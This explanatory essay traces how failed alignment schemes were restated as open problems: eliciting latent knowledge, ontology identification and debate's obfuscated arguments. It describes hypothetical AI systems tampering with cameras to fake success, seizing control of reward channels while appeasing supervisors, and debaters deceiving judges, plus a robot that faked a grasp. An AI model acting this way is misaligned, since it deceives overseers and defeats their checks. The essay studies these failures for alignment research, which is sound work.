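# Turning a failed AI alignment scheme into an open problem

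## What it means to restate a failed scheme as a problem

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend. Much of the theoretical work starts from an alignment scheme, a proposed procedure for training or using an AI so that it behaves as intended. After someone proposes a scheme, that person or someone else looks for a way it could go badly wrong, and usually finds one.

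A failed scheme may drop out of discussion. In a few cases, though, researchers have identified the difficulty that defeated a scheme and restated it as a problem that people who reject the scheme can still work on. People can make progress on such a restatement without first agreeing on how to build a safe AI.

### Supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors

Developers shape the behaviour of AI systems partly by having people mark what a system did as good or bad, then training the system towards what they marked as good. This works only as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) noted in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that human judgement stops being a usable training signal once a task is too complicated for a human to evaluate directly.

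In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes the trouble as a loss of ground truth. A reviewer who can read a record of an AI's actions and see what is wrong with them can change the training and check again. If the AI's work is too complex to follow, or its flaws too subtle to catch, the reviewer can no longer do this reliably. Hubinger thought in November 2025 that current models had not yet reached that point. Reviewers sometimes wanted AI help with long records, but only because of their length.

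Training the AI to answer questions about what it is doing would not be enough to get around this. Beth Barnes explains in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) that people can train an AI only on questions whose answers they can recognise, and they can't recognise the answers to the questions that matter most. Overseers who lack the AI's knowledge may then approve plans that look good but have serious consequences they could not foresee.

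### Rating predicted camera footage

The simplest scheme that runs into this difficulty uses cameras. The alignment theorist Paul Christiano lays it out in *My research methodology* (2021), and it has three components:

1. A predictor, *P*, takes the camera footage so far, *o*, and a possible sequence of actions, *a*. It outputs the footage that the cameras would show if the AI took those actions, *P*(*o*, *a*).
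2. People watch samples of predicted footage and score them. A rating model, *R*, learns to predict their scores.
3. A planner searches through many action sequences and picks the one with the highest value of *R*(*P*(*o*, *a*)).

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the scheme to an AI that runs a vault holding a diamond. The vault has so many locks, sensors and moving parts that no human could work them all against a skilled thief, and the AI's plans are often far too complicated for a human to follow. Under this scheme, raters don't need to follow the plans, only to check whether the predicted footage shows the diamond still on its pedestal.

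In Christiano's account, the failure begins when the predictor comes to model the world better than the raters do. Some possible plans involve gaining influence in ways that the predictor represents accurately but no human would notice, then using that influence to corrupt the cameras so that they show a convincing fiction. The fiction can look better than any future the AI could really bring about, so the planner picks such a plan.

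In the formula, the diamond affects the score only through the footage, so two plans that lead to the same footage get the same score, even if one of them leaves the pedestal empty. It is also often easier to control what reaches a camera than to control the world in front of it, which gives plans that fake the footage an advantage. The AI doesn't have to dislike its owners or wish to deceive them to choose such a plan, because its planner searches for high scores and faking the footage is a way to get one.

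Christiano adds detail to check that the story holds together. The plan might be to change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole no human understands, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

A crude version of the same failure has happened in practice. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects using human feedback. The robot placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. The robot had no planner searching through predicted videos, and people could spot and correct its trick, which they could not do in Christiano's story.

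To forecast the vault footage correctly after the tampering, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. The information the raters need is therefore already somewhere inside it, and the restatement depends on this. Christiano, Cotra and Xu use "latent knowledge" to mean what a model has worked out to make its predictions but does not report.

### Failure stories, the worst case and cost

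The corrupted-camera scenario is a failure story, a concrete and plausible account of how a scheme produces a badly misaligned or uncompetitive AI. Researchers also call a failure story a counterexample. Christiano thinks this kind of tampering is pretty likely eventually, but far from certain and possibly a long way off.

That is enough for him to reject the scheme, because under his worst-case standard a single plausible failure story rules a scheme out, however unlikely the story is. The standard depends heavily on what counts as plausible, and readers of *My research methodology* pressed him on this in the comments. He answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows otherwise. He tests a story by adding detail to see whether it contradicts itself or something known about the world. He concedes that this is looser than the worst cases of ordinary computer science. There,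 a theorist can write down the exact graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can describe a whole world that precisely.

Christiano and colleagues are this strict partly because they fear that a method which works on human-level AI could break soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. The strictness is also practical, since thinking of one way for a scheme to fail is much quicker than finding out how it behaves in general. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), compares the attitude to that of cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a method designed for easier conditions may fail when there is a real eavesdropper. A method that survives the assumption will also work in easier conditions.

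One of Christiano's biggest worries about the approach is that no scheme could ever pass, and in 2021 he put the chance of finding one that appears to pass at 25 to 50 per cent. He also expected that failure would still yield simple, well-described situations in which misalignment looks unavoidable, which are useful starting points for restatements.

A scheme must also be competitive, meaning that it takes little more computation than training the same AI without the safety measure. If the safety measure takes much more, somebody will be tempted to go without it. This requirement also rules out solving the vault problem by throwing the predictor away or by having experts study every plan for a year.

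### Schemes that try to strengthen the judge

The raters in the vault case know too little, so a natural response is to help them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a form of iterated amplification that trains an AI to imitate a human who has the current AI's help, then repeats the process with the improved AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, which trains two AIs to argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, so that the judge can assess questions they couldn't answer alone. Imitative generalization searches for the human-readable body of knowledge that best lets humans predict the data, then has humans use it to answer questions.

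### What researchers can do after a failure

Researchers can patch the scheme. In the vault, this would mean more cameras, perhaps watching one another, and more careful raters. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it sensible to have many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan may defeat the extra sensors, and the owner is in the odd position of buying more and more equipment to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

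Developers could also abandon the scheme and refuse to build any AI that picks incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. That avoids the problem for careful developers, but if such AIs turn out to be very effective, others will have strong reasons to build them anyway.

Researchers can also accept the risk as unlikely. Shlegeris tests whether this is reasonable by asking if anything is selecting for the bad outcome. If a training process could produce many different models and has no tendency to favour the dangerous ones, the risk depends on how common those models are, and making them rarer is real progress. Rarity gives little protection when a search is working against its overseers, because a thorough planner will find the one plan in a million that fools the raters and scores above all the rest. Someone who wants to accept the risk in the vault example therefore has to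 argue that no such camera-tampering plan exists, or that the planner could not find it. Christiano allows for arguments of this sort by sometimes adding an explicit assumption about the world and discarding the failure stories that violate it, which lets others challenge the assumption.

The remaining option is to restate the difficulty as a problem, which a researcher can do alongside the others. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human participants. They patched a series of faults in the rules, then wrote up as an open problem the one fault they could not fix.

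### The parts of a restatement

Christiano, Cotra and Xu close their report with a self-contained statement of the problem they took from the camera scheme. Fitted to the vault, a restatement of this kind has four parts:

1. A setting kept from the scheme. A model has learned to predict what the cameras will show, and it does so better than any person could. The planner and the raters can go, but the predictor has to stay, because the missing information is inside it.
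2. The case that broke the scheme. A sequence of actions corrupts the camera, the predictor forecasts the resulting footage correctly, and no human who watches that footage can tell that anything happened.
3. The requirement left unmet. People need some way to get the fact of the tampering out of the model, at little more cost than training the model in the first place.
4. A test of success that does not mention the scheme. Somebody asks the trained model a plain question about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The model must not give one answer when it has clearly worked out that another is better. It must also predict about as well, and run about as fast, as it would have done without the change.

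The fourth part lets outsiders work on the problem. The original statement covers models trained to predict video, label images or act in an environment for a reward, and it doesn't require cameras. A researcher who thinks the vault's planner is a terrible idea can therefore still try to meet the test. The test's weak point is the phrase "clearly worked out". Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of what a model knows. They rely on cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knows something, such as a model that correctly forecasts every visible effect of a theft while denying that the theft took place.

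An attempted restatement can easily lack one of these parts. "Make the cameras impossible to tamper with" has a setting and a breaking case, but it is useful only to someone who still wants to run the camera scheme. "Stop the AI from deceiving us" isn't tied to any one scheme, but it includes no case to check a proposed answer against.

Three restatements are old enough to compare. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an AI's model of the world correspond to the concepts humans use. It goes back to 2011, when de Blanc pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a goal defined in terms of an agent's current model may become undefined when the agent adopts a better one. The obfuscated arguments problem came out of work on debate in December 2020. It concerns long arguments that reach false conclusions through a few errors neither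 debater can locate. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report its latent knowledge honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu published it under that name in December 2021, after work on amplification and imitative generalization.

### A restatement is a claim about causes

Someone who restates a failed scheme as a problem is claiming that the stated difficulty caused the failure, rather than some incidental detail of the scheme, and this claim can be false. In the vault, a person might blame the number of cameras or the inattention of the raters. If they were right, a patch would be enough and there would be no deep problem to state. Another diagnosis is that the fault lies in the planner, because any search that maximises somebody's ratings will find the errors in those ratings. On that view, the search has to change, and getting the predictor to report the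 tampering might be useful but would leave the cause in place.

One way to test such a claim is to change the supposedly incidental details and see whether the failure comes back. Christiano, Cotra and Xu do this by argument. They grant that debate, amplification and imitative generalization overcome every other objection, use each to give the humans better information, and argue that a model could still conceal tampering. Barnes and Christiano had some experimental evidence for their own claim. Their debates followed a strict structure, which might have caused the failure, so they also looked at debates in free text. They found obfuscated arguments there too and concluded that the problem was "not just an artifact" of their format. They were less sure how much these arguments helped a dishonest debater in free debate, where there are many easier ways to mislead a judge.

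## Ontology identification, 2011–2020

The oldest of the three problems predates the camera scheme by a decade. It came from people who pictured an AI as an agent with a model of the world, which improves as the agent learns, and a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The agent takes the actions with the highest expected number. To align such an agent, a programmer has to write the right utility function. It can be defined in terms of the objects in the agent's model or the inputs from its sensors, but both options fail, for different reasons.

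### Goals about objects in a model

An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to describe the world. Programmers can write a utility function by hand only over an ontology they understand, which usually means one they designed themselves. But de Blanc points out that an agent that can never revise its ontology is not very powerful. He therefore considers an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and later replaces it with a better one.

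His example is an agent that is taught classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the utility function does too. When the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are not fundamental in its new ontology and may not appear in it at all, which leaves the utility function with nothing to measure. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Nobody has changed the goal, but it has lost its meaning because the agent learned a theory that makes better predictions.

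### Goals about sensory inputs

A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its inputs, which keep the same form however much its model changes. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops those that don't match its observations. One part of each input is a reward, and AIXI picks the actions with the highest expected total reward.

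De Blanc rejects this approach in a paragraph, because the reward only stands in for the changes people want in the world. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, makes the case at length. Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the institute that published de Blanc's paper. He starts from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter had built on the same foundations as AIXI:

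*LH*(*A*) = Σ 2^(−⟨*M*⟩) · *R*(*M*, *A*)

The sum runs over programs *M* that could be the agent's environment. ⟨*M*⟩ is the length of the program in bits, so simple environments count for more, and *R*(*M*, *A*) is the total reward that agent *A* receives in environment *M*. Nothing else that happens in *M* affects the score.

Soares imagines an agent that gets its reward when smiling human faces appear on its video feed. A high-scoring agent would very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. If human supervisors instead handed out the reward themselves and penalised any attempt to seize control of it, a capable enough agent would keep them happy while it looked for a way to take over the reward channel permanently. Sensors that are hard to fool help only while achieving the real goal remains the easiest way to get the reward, and Soares thinks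 nobody can guarantee that. He cites Bird and Layzell's 2002 report of an automated search for a circuit that would oscillate. The search instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

This is the same fault as in the vault, where two plans that produce the same footage get the same score. Soares concludes that it has no general fix as long as rewards are based on sensory data. A measure of success has to depend on what happened in the world, which again raises the question of how to find where a model represents the things people care about.

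### De Blanc's map from the new model to the old

De Blanc proposes keeping the old utility function and building a translator. He works with finite-state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. Each time the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The new state determines the probabilities of what the agent senses. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*(*x*) gives the transition probabilities. A single matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensation in each state.

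Call the old model 0 and the new one 1. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent can then value a new state by translating it through φ and averaging the old utilities. To find φ he also needs a map in the other direction, ψ, and he chooses the pair that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁(*x*) ‖ ψ*T*₀(*x*)φ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀(*x*) ‖ φ*T*₁(*x*)ψ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

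*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two sensor terms, but his explanation in words matches the version above.) In the first term, the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of action *x* there and translates the result back. The term is small if the result is close to the new model's direct prediction. The second term compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will sense, and the last two terms make the same comparisons in the opposite direction.

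He tried the method on a corridor. The agent at first models the corridor as four squares and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. It got stuck at several different answers, and the best of them was this φ:

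| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends map to the ends, and the new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3. Since only old square 4 had value, only new square 5 has value, which is what most people would expect.

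The corridor is an easy case, though, because the agent can sense the right-hand end directly. A goal about its inputs would have worked just as well. If the programmers had wanted the agent on old square 2, the same map would give new square 2 a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about one half. The search produced these values without anyone choosing them, and it's hard to say whether they are right.

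De Blanc's method has a deeper weakness, because it requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Suppose the old model has one state with a real diamond and one with a perfect fake. They look alike, and the agent's actions lead into and out of them in the same way. Swapping the two in the map leaves the score unchanged, so the method could attach the diamond's value to the fake. Christiano and colleagues think the method is vulnerable to the same sort of counterexample they raise against later proposals, and note that de Blanc never claimed it would work in the worst case.

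He calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it covers only finite-state ones. His open questions include how to handle continuous models, models with different time steps, and agents whose sensors are replaced. He also asks how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### The diamond maximizer

Soares called the general problem ontology identification and illustrated it with a simpler example, an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The agent scores for every carbon atom covalently bonded to four others, and scores more the longer the atom stays that way. This goal seems to have an exact physical definition, so the example avoids the difficulty of saying what humans value. But a programmer still has to find the carbon atoms in a model that is just some program that predicts well.

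Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, describes a diamond maximizer, an imaginary AI that has unlimited computing power and should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The page uses this example to isolate two things the programmer may not know. The first is what diamond is really made of, because today's physics may be incomplete. The second is how the AI's model represents diamond, which would be a difficulty even if physics were finished.

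The page then describes a case where the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. Their AI's model represents each atom as a token with a type number and a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the carbon tokens (type 6) whose list contains exactly four other carbon tokens. This count is the amount of diamond as long as the AI models the world this way.

Now the AI learns nuclear physics. If it replaces its model with one built from protons, neutrons and electrons, the new model has no type-6 tokens. The count is then zero for every plan, so the AI has no reason to prefer one plan to another. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and would go on counting. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it.

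The programmers might instead forbid the AI to change its ontology. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. The count is then always defined, but the AI still has to explain the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest available explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's webcam. AIXI-atomic would then choose actions to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation, with unpredictable effects in the real one.

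Arbital's explanation is that an agent that assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that thinks they are possible but values them all equally. Since all real diamond is made of quarks, AIXI-atomic is in practice indifferent to it.

Even a successful rebinding involves choices that the original goal did not settle. Carbon-14 has the same number of protons as ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds, but it has two more neutrons. The old definition could not distinguish the two, so it does not determine whether carbon-14 counts toward the goal. Arbital compares this to asking how far our concern for persons should extend to chimpanzees, once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them.

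According to Arbital, the problem is likely to arise well before an AI overturns physics. A realistic AI would think about wings when working on aerodynamics and about atoms when doing chemistry, rather than model an aeroplane atom by atom. It could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of, and a utility function tied to the old representation would still break.

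### Ways of finding the diamond

Arbital suggests restricting the AI to models that people can search. AIXI may use any program that predicts its inputs, including one that simulates a whole universe in which an advanced civilisation works out the predictions. To find the amount of diamond in that model, a programmer would have to locate the civilisation and decode its thoughts. In a model made of causes and effects, the programmer could at least search for the cause of a picture of a diamond, or for anything with the right pattern of parts and bonds. This might still fail if the causal model's best explanation of the world was a simulation of some other program.

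The AI could also ask its programmers whenever it was unsure what counted as diamond. But it would first have to find the programmers in its model. If it defines them as being made of carbon atoms, the same problem comes back.

In comments beneath the Arbital page, a reader objected that the problem looks like an artifact of the diamond example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world. Everyone agrees that this is hopeless for human values, the reader argued, and a serious proposal would have the AI learn from its perceptions what a word such as "programmer" refers to. The AI could then use the same learning to work out what the word refers to under a new theory of physics. The reader added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised much the same concern.

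This is a good objection to the way Arbital poses the problem, because ontological crises threaten hand-written definitions most, and few people now expect to align an AI with one. It is a less convincing reason to drop the problem, since an AI that learns its concepts from perceptions can learn a concept of what looks like diamond rather than of diamond itself. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem, but thought this was a strange way to attack it.

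### Environmental goals

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) next restated the problem in terms of machine learning. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they ask how to train a system to pursue goals about its environment even when it could fool its sensors, and they call these generalizable environmental goals. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of wanting one apricot on a plate when the agent receives only a video feed and a signal from a person pressing a button.

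In the example Taylor and colleagues use, the goal is no longer written down. People train a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a human who presses a button when there is food. The system could put a sandwich in the room, or it could print a picture of a sandwich, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the human into pressing the button. The training data fit both behaviours equally well. The difficulty is that the data don't determine which feature of the world the system should learn to pursue, and it arises even though no ontology has changed.

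Taylor and colleagues sketch an answer. Take a state *G* in which there is certainly a sandwich, and learn a function *f* that compresses each state of the system's model into a few numbers. Then define the value of a state *S* by how close it is to *G*:

*U*(*S*) = −‖*f*(*S*) − *f*(*G*)‖²

If *f* keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, it should separate a real sandwich from a printed one, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. This fails if the system plugs itself into a virtual reality of its own making, where every future observation matches those of a room with a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider the moment just before the system plugs itself in. The system could still look around then and see no sandwich, so *f* should place this state far from *G*. If *f* also cannot move far in a single step, the state just after must be far from *G* too, and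 the virtual sandwich gets a low value.

They present this as an idea worth exploring that needs formal and experimental work. Christiano and colleagues like the intuition but say they could not turn it into a promising approach.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's crisis happens within one agent, when a new model of the world replaces its old one. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) instead considers a human and an AI with different models. The AI is supposed to help the human pursue their values, and its model may be much better than the human's.

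Wentworth treats the human as an ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility. Such a person cares mostly about latent variables, which are things they infer but never observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People care about the true values of these variables. For example, they want strangers to be happy, whether or not they ever find out. But the variables belong to the person's model, and some may match nothing in the world, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do, and what "correspond" means.

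With the words "if any", Wentworth adds the requirement that a solution be able to recognise when there is nothing to map to. De Blanc's method always returns a map, however bad the fit.

Wentworth uses the problem to explain several failures that look unrelated. If an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds, they will rank a world lower when they notice mass graves in it, and the AI may learn to keep mass killings out of the news. If it asks them to rank its actions, they have to predict the consequences with their own, worse model, and some actions may not fit into that model, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. If it watches what people do instead, it can't learn from their choices how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices never affect. An AI that adopts the human's model will predict badly. If it keeps its own, that model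 may not contain the things the human values. Wentworth called the problem "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now".

Wentworth took the name "pointers problem" from Abram Demski, who had used it in posts such as *Stable Pointers to Value II*, where he compared ways of learning human values with ways of giving an AI environmental goals. Demski endorsed Wentworth's account in the comments but doubted that researchers should look for a general method of matching models and impose it from outside. He argued that if an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and its user doesn't, the user has no reason to trust its plans, even if it has the user's values exactly right. Demski wanted the AI to learn how people would, on reflection, endorse revising their own concepts. His later post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, treats Wentworth's question as one of several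 related problems that readers had been conflating.

### Model splintering

"Model splintering" is Stuart Armstrong's term for when an idea that was clear in one model becomes ambiguous or loses its force in a more detailed one. Carbon-14 is a small example, because "carbon" went from one category to several. Armstrong wanted to study the step from one imperfect model to the next without assuming a perfect final model that both approximate. An AI moving to a new model might notice that its goal could be extended in several natural but conflicting ways, and become cautious or ask for help.

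Christiano and colleagues point out that this assumes a partial translation between the models, in which the AI already knows what the old concept refers to in ordinary cases and needs help only with unusual ones. They describe model splintering as the half of ontology identification they set aside, because they would be satisfied with correct answers in plain cases, such as whether a diamond is missing.

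### How far the problem came from a failed scheme

None of these texts analyzes the failure of a scheme that somebody had defended. De Blanc comes closest to finding the problem directly. He asks what would happen to a hand-written goal if the agent changed its ontology, and he discusses AIXI only as a way to avoid this problem. The one proposal he tests is his own attempted solution.

Soares starts from other people's work. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced his paper, describes the paper as an attempt to formalize two problems by analogy with earlier ones. He finds ontology identification by asking what Hutter's formal problem leaves out when the agent has to achieve something in the real world. But Hutter's problem defined what it takes to act intelligently, and nobody had offered it as a way to make an AI safe.

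The Arbital page builds a design, AIXI-atomic, to show how it breaks, and calls the example unrealistic. The page looks most like a record of failure because it presents a design, a breakdown and a diagnosis. Taylor and colleagues begin with the ordinary practice of training systems on sensory data. Wentworth states a general problem first, then treats failed ways of learning human values as symptoms of it.

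The idea that failed was a way of writing goals, and it failed in thought experiments. It was hardly a scheme, so the problem was easy to separate from any particular one. The thought experiments also left little to check an answer against. De Blanc's corridor is the only case in these texts where anyone ran a proposed translation and looked at the result.

Christiano and colleagues came to the problem by another route, after finding that schemes such as imitative generalization could fail because an AI's model had no human-readable equivalent. They made ontology identification a central part of ELK in 2021 and acknowledged that MIRI's researchers had been interested in it long before them. They narrowed the problem to models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, and to questions with plain answers.

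## Debate and the obfuscated arguments problem, 2018–2020

Debate had defenders, published rules and a team at OpenAI that spent more than a year trying to make it work with human debaters, whereas hardly anyone had defended the hand-written goals behind ontology identification. When debate failed, the team could describe in detail how it had failed.

### The game

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game in which two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed number. A human judge then picks the winner, perhaps with instructions to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The debaters are normally two copies of one model, which is rewarded for winning during training. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate, because it should have learned to give answers that it could defend in one.

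"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of any of this, but each debater brings up facts that help them win. The debate ends when one of them has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind.

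In their debate over Bali and Alaska, Alice and Bob never discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A complete case for either place would include every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply, but a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues think that one line can be enough, because a strong opponent will have attacked the weakest point. They compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can watch two professionals finish the game and count the score.

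The scheme rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where the claim holds, an AI trained to win does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues offer some theoretical support for debate from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. The theory distinguishes polynomial growth, where the time or memory needed rises like *n*² or *n*³ with the size *n* of the question, from exponential growth, where it rises like 2ⁿ and soon exceeds what any computer could provide. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with *H*, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and work out which questions *H* could settle with the debaters' help.

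| Statements in the debate | When *H* says yes to question *q* | Questions this can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) accepts | P: *H* can work out the answer alone |
| One | Some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) accept | NP: *H* can check a solution once somebody finds it |
| Two | For some *x*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts whatever the reply *y* | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Polynomially many | For some *x*₀, whatever *x*₁, for some *x*₂, and so on | PSPACE: an algorithm with a polynomial amount of memory can find the answer, however long it takes |

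The last row is their main theorem. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfectly played debates always give the right answer. PSPACE includes playing games of limited length perfectly and counting exponentially large collections exactly. Most computer scientists think it is far larger than NP.

Their example of a count is the number of primes up to some limit. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6. She has to split her claim in two, and says there are 4 up to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second half, which is false. Alice splits it into 1 prime from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second half again, and she claims 1 prime among 13 and 14 and 1 among 15 and 16. Bob challenges the claim about 15 and 16. Alice must now say that 15 is prime or that 16 is, and the judge can check that neither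 is.

Narrowing sixteen numbers to one takes four halvings, and narrowing 2ⁿ numbers takes only *n*. The judge does some addition and tests one number, however large the original count. Bob's job is hard because at every halving he must know which half of Alice's claim is false. With numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, he would need to know counts that no computer could work out by any published method. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

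Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect any trainable system to reach all of PSPACE. They listed unlimited debaters among the assumptions a better theory should drop. They wrote that no real system plays perfectly, so what matters is how nearly perfect debaters behave. They hoped such debaters would still be honest, but called this "far from a solid argument".

### Testing debate

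"AI safety via debate" (2018) reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise a digit from six of its non-blank pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two players who could see the whole picture took turns revealing three pixels each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. In these debates, the player arguing for the false digit had to name it in advance. Without that rule, accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4 per cent.

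This was a good result in a very small game. Neither player could lie about a pixel, every debate lasted six moves, and the players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The result gave little indication of what would happen in a long argument that neither debater fully understood.

Language models of the time could not hold a serious debate in words, so the next tests used people in place of the AIs. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a team's work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They reasoned that a physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson has a reason to give lazy and wrong ones. Rules that made human experts honest with lay judges might do the same for an AI that knew more physics than any person.

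The debaters understood physics well, and the judges knew little of it. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a clearly worse one. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount. Bright judges often got such questions wrong, while the debaters could be sure of the answers.

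The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early free-text debates fell far short of this. Crowd workers rushed the task. Smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate still could not pick the right answer reliably. The team stopped gathering statistics and began to work on the rules. They ran debates until something failed, then designed a rule to deal with the failure.

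By 2020 the testing had become more formal. The team accepted judges only if they answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. In August, Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The judges had five minutes for the final round.

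The team had also decided that if debate could not work, they should end up with a clearly stated problem that showed why, at least for some class of questions.

### Faults that new rules repaired

At first, dishonest debaters dodged questions. In one debate, the honest player asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest player pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own to take control of the conversation. The team responded by structuring the debates. Each debater listed a few claims and objected to the other's, then the debate moved to one disputed claim and repeated the process. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest claim.

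Narrow claims made it easier for a dishonest debater to exploit ambiguous wording. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning defended the step under attack, and the honest debater struggled to explain the trick in only 250 characters.

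The repair was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument the opponent is attacking. If it always answers the same way, a lying debater has to keep to one meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge. Human debaters can't be copied, so for them the team suggested going back and replaying the debate, or asking a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

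Cross-examination also improved the theoretical result, because it in effect commits a debater to every detail of an argument at the start, even if the argument is exponentially long. When debaters have unlimited computing power, this expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time.

Another trick was to make only true claims that together suggested something false. The honest debater had to choose a claim to attack, but none of them was wrong. Barnes and Christiano say the team added a question to every round, asking which overall answer was better given the answers so far, and an honest debater could choose to pursue that question.

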